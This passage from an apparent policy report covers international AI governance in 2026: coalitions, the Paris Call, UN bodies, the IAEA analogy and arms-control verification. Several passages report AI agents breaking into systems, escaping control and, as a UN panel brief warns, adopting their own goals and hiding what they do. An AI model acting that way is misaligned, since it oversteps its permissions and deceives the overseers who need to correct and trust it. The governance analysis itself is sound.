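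The Trump administration has been more willing to form coalitions around supply than around safety. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes their aim as protecting critical technology supply chains amid competition with China. If the members made safety testing a condition of access to chips, Pax Silica would become much like Nordhaus's club, with a far stronger penalty than any of the coalitions on AI safety have.

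### The middle-power initiative

In September, leaders of several medium-sized powers began to organise without the United States. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to ask for support, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron, and France was pressing the UN Security Council to take up the subject. The leaders and aides who spoke to Zeff and colleagues saw Washington as reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology that was driving American growth.

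Zeff and colleagues describe Carney's own idea as a worldwide "technology stability" body to help develop norms and limits for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up after the financial crisis to coordinate bank and market regulation. It has no treaty behind it and cannot punish members. Members agree on standards, write them into their own laws and review one another's progress. A similar body for AI could start work without a long negotiation, but the financial board depends on the participation of the countries with the largest banks, including the United States and China.

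Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short paper on September 21. The full text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
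- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and South Africa, signed this version, as did the president of the European Commission. It remained open to other signatories. The paper is an open pledge, so a country that ignores it loses nothing. Its third demand is also modest, since the signatories asked UN members only to explore a new institution.

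By the next day, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). France's absence is odd, given Macron's part in the wider effort. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker a global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

### The International Network

Common testing rules are of little use if two laboratories test the same model and get different results. Governments began working on this problem at the Seoul summit in 2024, where they agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,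 Evaluation and Science.

Members compare methods and run joint tests. In an early exercise, several institutes tested the same open model and found that small differences in their procedures could change the results. This is useful to know before governments accept one another's tests, the way aviation regulators accept one another's safety certificates. The network has no power to block a model or demand access to one. Its technical focus has probably made it easier for the United States to take part, because members can compare measurements without agreeing on what to forbid.

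### The Paris Call

On November 9, Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, for a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories. Six were governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten were companies: Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. Four civil society groups also supported the call, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation.

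The full text, which the Dutch government published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments:

1. **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a shared public repository for them. The tests will focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on loss of control over AI.
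2. **Responsibility.** Developers will follow the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They will disclose the known risks of their models and keep a way to shut them down, including during training and internal use. Governments accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries.
3. **Warning.** All parties will share information about incidents and work on early-warning systems. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

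Some of these promises go further than the Seoul commitments. The promise of a shutdown mechanism, for example, also covers unreleased models. Other promises have wide loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which allows a company to carry on as before.

The passage on incident alerts is similar. The signatories describe rapid alert systems as essential and want a common way to classify incidents. They also want companies and governments to share timely information, among themselves and with each other, about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and early signs of serious harm. But the text does not set a reporting threshold or a deadline, or say who should receive the warning. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would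 help". When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics, a promise like this would have given OpenAI a reason to warn the Australian government quickly, but no duty to do so by a set date.

The published versions of the Paris Call differ on which areas need immediate results. The Canadian text names transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also name verification.

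Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined by November 10, bringing the number of governments to nine. The Dutch list of that date includes nine companies but not Sakana AI. Britain and Norway then announced closer cooperation on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Still, 15 of the 20 countries behind the September paper, including Germany and Australia, were missing from the Dutch list.

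The United States did not sign either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta were also absent. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a research and advocacy group, complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc also points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so each developer can still decide how much risk to accept.

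Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had made a broader case against voluntary rules in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. It predicted that parties would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles, and called for an equivalent of the IAEA to set common red lines and check that developers respect them. The record of the Seoul commitments is mixed. In 2025, 60% of the signatories had published a framework, which some might not have done without the pledge. Fewer companies would probably have backed a declaration that demanded binding limits.

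### Can middle powers act alone?

Supporters of the middle-power approach can point to the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. More than 160 states joined anyway, the legal trade in mines almost disappeared, and for many years the United States kept to most of the rules without signing. However, landmines were cheap weapons that most armies could do without. Some members also left when their sense of danger changed. Finland, now a leader of the AI initiative, withdrew from the treaty in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia.

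Middle powers have more leverage over AI than their lack of frontier developers suggests. They can set conditions for access to their markets. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks if they sell in Europe, wherever they have their headquarters, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Middle powers can also seek commitments directly from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the Paris Call, although the US government did not. Chip production gives some middle powers further leverage, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals.

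The Netherlands seems very unlikely to use ASML as leverage against the United States, though. ASML's chipmaking machines contain American parts, and Dutch security depends on NATO. The Dutch government has restricted sales of these machines to China, but at the US government's request.

What middle powers can achieve therefore depends on what they ask for, as it did in Nordhaus's simulations. Independent testing or prompt incident reports cost a developer little compared with losing European, British, Canadian and Japanese customers, so these governments could probably secure both. A long pause in development would cost far more. A company that expected to lose the race for the most capable AI by pausing might give up those markets instead, and its government might encourage it to. A group of middle powers could not make the United States or China slow down, and the only direct arrangement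 between those two countries is a narrow one on AI incidents.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only when a crisis makes the harm from inaction too great to ignore. If so, middle powers could usefully agree now on tests, definitions and contact points that larger powers might adopt quickly in a crisis. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed within a year of India's nuclear test, which gave the main exporters a reason to agree. The weakness of this strategy is that progress would have to wait for a serious accident, and a frightened government might then choose secrecy or a faster race over cooperation. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 led to the September paper and the Paris Call, but neither Washington nor Beijing signed either one.

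### Clubs and poorer states

Coalitions often leave out the countries with the least power to protect themselves. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that governments of the Global South are bystanders while the companies whose agents escaped win the right to police themselves. Developing countries have made a similar complaint in arms control for decades, arguing that the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group work as cartels. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the BWC both promise members access to technology for peaceful purposes, yet a smaller group of mostly rich states decides who may buy it.

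A penalty can also be unfair to poor countries, which the worked example does not show. Losing access to advanced chips or models hurts a poor country more if it cannot make its own, and testing is a greater burden if it has few experts. Such a country might join only to avoid the penalty, and then have to apply rules that it had no part in writing.

Defenders of coalitions reply that the founders can admit other states later. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and India joined the Australia Group in 2018. The AI coalitions have been more open from the start. Kenya helped found the International Network, Kenya and South Africa backed the September paper, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call within a day. But when admission requires consensus, a single member can keep a state out. China has blocked India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group since India applied in 2016.

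A better reply is that members can pay poorer states to join. In the worked example, a state was 8 worse off inside the coalition than outside. Either a penalty or a payment of 9 would persuade it to join, but the payment would leave it 1 better off than it was outside, while the penalty would leave it 8 worse off. The payment could take the form of trained evaluators, computing power or safer laboratories. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used both penalties and payments. Its members restricted trade with outsiders in ozone-depleting chemicals, and from the early 1990s richer members paid developing countries to replace those chemicals.

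Payments make the most sense in biotechnology, where one badly run laboratory can endanger everyone. A suppliers' group that denied such a laboratory safety equipment would make an accident more likely. In AI, the case for payments rests more on who suffers when something goes wrong, because few poor countries are close to building a frontier model. The September paper calls for every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but its signatories attached no money to that demand.

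## Global institutions

If richer countries are to pay for trained evaluators and safer laboratories abroad, someone has to collect the money, choose who receives it and check the results. States usually give such work to a multilateral institution. These bodies do five main jobs:

| Job | What it involves | A body that does it |
|---|---|---|
| **Assess the science** | Telling governments what researchers know and where they disagree | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
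| **Set standards** | Writing common rules for states to put into their own laws | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| **Share benefits** | Giving members technology, money or training | Gavi, which finances vaccines |
| **Inspect** | Checking whether members keep their promises | IAEA |
| **Respond to emergencies** | Sending warnings, experts and supplies | World Health Organization |

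A proposal for "a global AI body" is hard to judge until its supporters say what the body would do. A scientific panel can work with little more than experts and published research, but inspectors need permission to enter sites that governments and companies would rather keep closed.

### Four models for AI

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four bodies that could do some of these jobs for AI, and the main weaknesses of each:

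- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would build scientific consensus, as the IPCC does on climate. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, but there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI, and governments might politicise the findings.
- **An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. International standards are slow to write, and some states may see little reason to join.
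- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy or build advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly. It could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and access alone does little for a country without the infrastructure and training to use it.
- **An AI Safety Project** would bring researchers and computing power together, much as the CERN laboratory does for particle physics. Companies might refuse it access to their models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

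Ho and colleagues think the commission's aim is worthwhile in most circumstances. They are more cautious about the governance organization, because its value depends on who joins and how closely it checks them. It could collect states' reports on themselves, review their laws, or inspect large data centers. States are less likely to agree to more intrusive checks. None of the four bodies would respond to emergencies, a gap that the AI break-ins of summer 2026 have made more serious.

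### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to give the standards some force in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It works in three steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. An international organization checks each country's rules and enforcement, and certifies the country if they are good enough. It does not certify companies.
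3. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. In 2015, ICAO publicly flagged Thailand for poor safety oversight. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding routes, and the United States later did the same. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

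The main advantage is that international officials would not need to inspect a company's models, because national regulators would do that. But a regulator may be lenient with a company that its government wants to succeed. The import ban would be difficult to apply now that developers write so much software with AI, since customs officers cannot tell which model contributed to a product. And if the United States did not join, certified countries would have to give up American AI or abandon the ban.

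### How the IAEA came about

The first plan for international control of nuclear technology was much more ambitious than the IAEA. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

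The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls agreed afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, because Western countries and their allies could outvote it. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans were still armed, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

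President Eisenhower proposed a more limited plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity, and no country would have to disarm first. The Soviet Union objected that reactors could also produce material for bombs, but it eventually joined the negotiations. In October 1956, a conference of 81 states approved the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute, which took effect in July 1957.

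Under the statute, a country that received nuclear material or equipment through the agency had to accept inspections in return, to show that it was not using them to make weapons. The agency never became the large uranium bank that Eisenhower had imagined, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly. Its inspections also grew slowly. Most states without nuclear weapons had to put all their nuclear material under inspection only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the five recognised nuclear powers never had to.

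This exchange was risky because countries that received help with nuclear power also learned skills they could use to build a bomb. India's 1974 nuclear test showed that the Soviet objection had some merit.

### Would an IAEA for AI work?

OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month. The comparison holds only if AI has a scarce material to count, the agency can offer a benefit in return for inspection, the great powers agree, and there is enough time.

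Inspectors can count uranium and plutonium, and the closest equivalent in AI is computing power. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in four years. A rule that covered only billion-dollar projects would soon miss equally dangerous models. Defenders reply that an agency could concentrate on the frontier, where new dangers appear first and where training still needs very large data centers. This could give governments a few years to prepare for each new danger, but not lasting control over it.

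The agency would also need something to offer. In the 1950s, few countries could build a reactor without help. Today, AI companies already sell access to their models in most of the world, and anyone can download an open model. Defenders of the idea point out that advanced chips, the newest models and entry to rich markets are still scarce. These might persuade a country that is far behind, but would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have frontier AI and are the countries an inspector would most want to visit.

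The IAEA never solved the problem of restraining the leading powers, because it offered civilian nuclear technology in exchange for inspections to states that had no bombs. An agency that restrained the leading AI developers would be closer to the international atomic authority that Bernard Baruch proposed in 1946, which was never created. The best reply is that the leading developers could offer each other the right to inspect a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such an exchange in their missile treaties, but only decades after Baruch's proposal.

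Defenders also note that the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the IAEA during the Cold War, having come to share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The United States and China may likewise want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and neither wants to lose control of its own systems. These shared interests are enough for some agreements, but the American government currently rejects any global body with power over AI.

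The IAEA's statute took effect 43 months after Eisenhower's speech. At its current rate, the AI time horizon would grow about 4,000-fold in that time, although nobody knows whether the trend will last. Defenders answer that governments could build on existing institutions instead of creating a new agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that the network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and have authority to pause development. Governments would still have to give the institutes that authority, which is the part of the negotiation most likely to be slow.

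### What exists for AI

By late 2026, states had set up several bodies and agreements for AI, none of which had inspectors.

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | Powers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Scientific Panel** | 40 experts | Reviews research | A preliminary report and a first brief |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All UN members | Hosts discussion | First full meeting in July 2026 |
| **UN Security Council** | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Can bind all UN members | Briefing on frontier AI in September 2026 |
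| **Council of Europe convention** | European and other states | Creates legal duties for states that ratify | A treaty, open for signature since 2024 |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 29 founding states | Promotes cooperation and governance | A founding agreement, signed in July 2026 |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI closely resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It covers only non-military AI and reviews existing research instead of doing its own.

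The Panel publishes a report every year, with short briefs in between that receive less scientific scrutiny. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in the Panel too, but richer countries strongly opposed it. Without government review and approval, the Panel is faster and more independent, though governments may find it easier to ignore conclusions they had no part in approving. Its independence from industry is less clear, because four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

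The Panel's preliminary report came out on July 1 and covered seven areas, from AI science to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the central problem it describes is that governments that wait for firm evidence before making rules may by then have lost their chance to prevent harm. Even a yearly report dates quickly. In July, the Panel estimated that the complexity of AI tasks doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). METR's estimate in November was 3.6 months.

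The Panel's first brief came much faster, on September 21, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), traced the attack to a combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety.

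Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the July report defines AI almost without mentioning the people who build it, which makes them harder to hold responsible. This is a reasonable complaint about a document that many governments will copy from. The September brief is better in this respect because it examines a particular company's failure.

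The Global Dialogue opened with an event in New York in September 2025 and held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Its main value is that small states can question the Panel and the large AI powers in the same room. It will soon lose an important supporter when Guterres steps down as Secretary-General after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for AI governance.

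**The Security Council.** France called the Council's meeting of September 23, 2026. The Council had discussed AI since 2023, but this was its first meeting about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify what models can do and common testing standards. Altman called for common ways to measure capabilities and risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

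Governments disagreed about who should act on these requests. France wanted countries to write rules together at the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls and any dialogue must be based on consensus, as Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband hoped to use the G20 to agree on a single set of global standards. The Council could in principle order every state to regulate frontier AI, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such an order.

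The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. A state that signs does not have to carry out the treaty until it ratifies it, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members.

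States that ratify the treaty must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, they can either apply the treaty's rules or take other suitable measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it generally exempts systems still in development unless testing could interfere with human rights. It could help a person whom an automated system has unfairly refused a benefit, but it would do much less to prevent a company from losing control of its agents.

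China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, so the organization has a firmer legal basis than the coalitions behind the Paris Call. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South. Guterres attended the launch and said that every nation needs "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

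Its stated aim, to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, could cover almost anything. The account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no inspections or binding limits. The organization may be most useful for sharing benefits, which poorer countries have asked for and the Western-led coalitions have mostly neglected. Its obvious weakness as a safety body is that the country with the most frontier developers is not a member.

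### The American and Chinese positions

At the Security Council, Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. In June, Helberg had called a similar idea "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS. He meant that a country should measure its independence by what it can contribute to future breakthroughs, and should not try to build every part of the supply chain at home.

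The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is open to international oversight within the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should be free to choose their AI technology. He also warned against "a petty us-vs.-them clique" that forces others to take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

This position suits China because developing countries have a majority at the UN, and many of them share its dislike of technology blocs and export controls. Supporting global oversight also commits China to little while American opposition prevents that oversight from being established. The offer may still be sincere, but a better test of that would be whether China would let foreign evaluators examine its own frontier models.

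The two presidents repeated their positions at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump had also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account did not describe any specific safety mechanism.

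Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on one principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since "involved" could mean approving every strike or only switching the system on. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety. Both governments seem more willing to make narrow promises to each other than to give a global body power over them.

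### Universal membership and consensus

A body that every state joins can reach even the least careful laboratories, which is especially valuable in biotechnology. States are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Many such bodies decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. This protects small states from larger ones and makes it harder for a government to disown a rule later.

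Consensus works well for general principles. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote. The United States had drafted it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution encouraged safe and trustworthy AI but created no legal duties.

Strict rules are much harder to agree on. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members has an independent 99% chance of accepting a rule. The chance that they all accept is 0.99^193, or about 14%. For a group of 20, it is about 82%. These figures are only illustrative, because governments influence one another. But they help explain why negotiators remove anything a single member might reject.

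The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and works by consensus, so a single member can block a treaty. India did this in 1996 to a treaty banning nuclear tests, and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. The conference has not produced a treaty since. AI makes such delays more harmful, and the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* compares the UN's procedures to something from the age of telegrams.

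A smaller group of countries can move faster, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) expects the mostly allied countries that signed the Seoul declaration to do so. Ho and colleagues accept that small groups may have to handle urgent risks first, but warn that this may make it harder to bring in other countries later. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) identifies a similar difficulty for a single global organization, which has to attract members while making strict rules for them.

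Some global bodies avoid part of this problem by voting. ICAO's council adopts standards by a two-thirds majority, and a state that cannot comply must tell the others how its practice differs. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds even those who voted against it. Members have usually reached consensus anyway, perhaps because a government that can be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

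A similar rule would let an AI body update its safety thresholds without a new treaty each time. But the United States and China would have to agree in advance that other countries could outvote them. The Soviet Union refused this in 1946, and Kratsios's statements suggest that the United States would refuse it now.

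## Verification: checking that promises are kept

Governments are more willing to accept strict rules when they can tell whether their rivals obey them. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its promise. Transparency is broader, since a government can be open about its work without having promised anything. A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information, without inspections, meant to reduce suspicion.

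A government that publishes a list of its high-security laboratories is practising transparency. If governments agree to exchange such lists every year, the exchange is a confidence-building measure. Verification starts when outsiders can check the lists against other evidence, for instance by visiting the laboratories, and judge whether each government has kept its promises.

### Why states refuse inspection

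Rivals could often save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the danger of inspection helps explain this, since fear of cheating alone would not stop a state from proving its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere. An inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

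A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a state that tried to arm in secret would use resources worth 2, have a 20% chance of success in a given period, and gain 50 if it succeeded. The expected gain from trying is 0.2 × 50 − 2, or 8. But the state would lose the benefits of the agreement, worth 10, if it succeeded, because its new weapons would come to light, or if inspectors detected a failed attempt. If inspectors detect a failed attempt with probability *d*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*). To make this loss at least as large as the gain, *d* must be at least 75%.

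If the weapon is slower to build and the chance of success is only 10%, trying is worth 3, and a detection probability of about 22% is enough to deter it. If inspections that detect more than 60% of violations would leave the state open to attack, it can accept a limit on the slow weapon but not on the fast one.

This matches what happened between the world wars. The great powers limited their largest warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only intrusive inspections would have worked. Britain refused these, partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down.

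Iraq is a more tragic case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

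The model assumes that a state will act when it catches a cheat. NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the negotiations. In the first example, if the rival responded to only half the violations it detected, even perfect inspection would deter no better than a 50% chance of detection, which is too low. The model also assumes that both sides want a deal. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a question to settle before the technical problem of inspection.

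Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could make inspection less dangerous: a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state complies, better remote sensors, and more open societies, which have fewer secrets to lose. Nuclear agreements have relied heavily on neutral inspectors and remote sensors.

### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA acts as a neutral inspector for civilian nuclear material. Its system, known as safeguards, works much like a financial audit:

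1. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where.
2. Inspectors visit, count the items, measure samples and compare the results with the state's records.
3. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. The agency investigates any discrepancy and draws a conclusion about the state.

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the figures. Each type of material also has a detection time, the period within which inspectors aim to notice that some is missing. The agency bases these periods roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

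| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium** | 8 kg | One month, or three if it is in used reactor fuel |
| **Highly enriched uranium** | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three if it is in used reactor fuel |
| **Less enriched uranium** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Counting works well for sealed fuel rods but less well for liquids and powders. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore also depend on cameras, seals and instruments that monitor the process continuously.

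A more basic weakness came to light in 1991 in Iraq, where IAEA inspectors had little means of searching for anything the government had not declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the agency's inspections. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The agency's inspectors had correctly counted the material that Iraq declared, and had regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre that housed part of the secret programme.

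The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, related research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of undeclared work. In about 2021, the IAEA counted 136 states with a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

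But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed nuclear sites that the agency inspected, Iran suspended all cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials accused the agency of paving the way for the attack, which it denied. Whether or not the accusation is true, a state that expects an attack has good reason to worry about what inspectors know, even if they work for a neutral body.

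Inspectors checked only "selected facilities" in the five recognised nuclear powers in 2024, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Even where inspectors have wider access, detecting a violation does not guarantee that it will be corrected. In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access and tested a bomb in 2006.

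### Inspecting missiles and warheads

The first arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, in the 1970s, limited missile silos and submarines that satellites could count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss, so the two countries also inspected each other directly.

American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". As Coe and Vaynman recount, the US government then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty gave inspectors less access. At a Soviet missile plant that still made a permitted missile, for example, a sensor at the gate could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the permitted missile's design. The two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991.

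Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, it relied on its own intelligence, and Russia denied the charge. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose with the warheads under covers. The inspectors counted the covered objects, which let them check the number without seeing the warheads' design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020.

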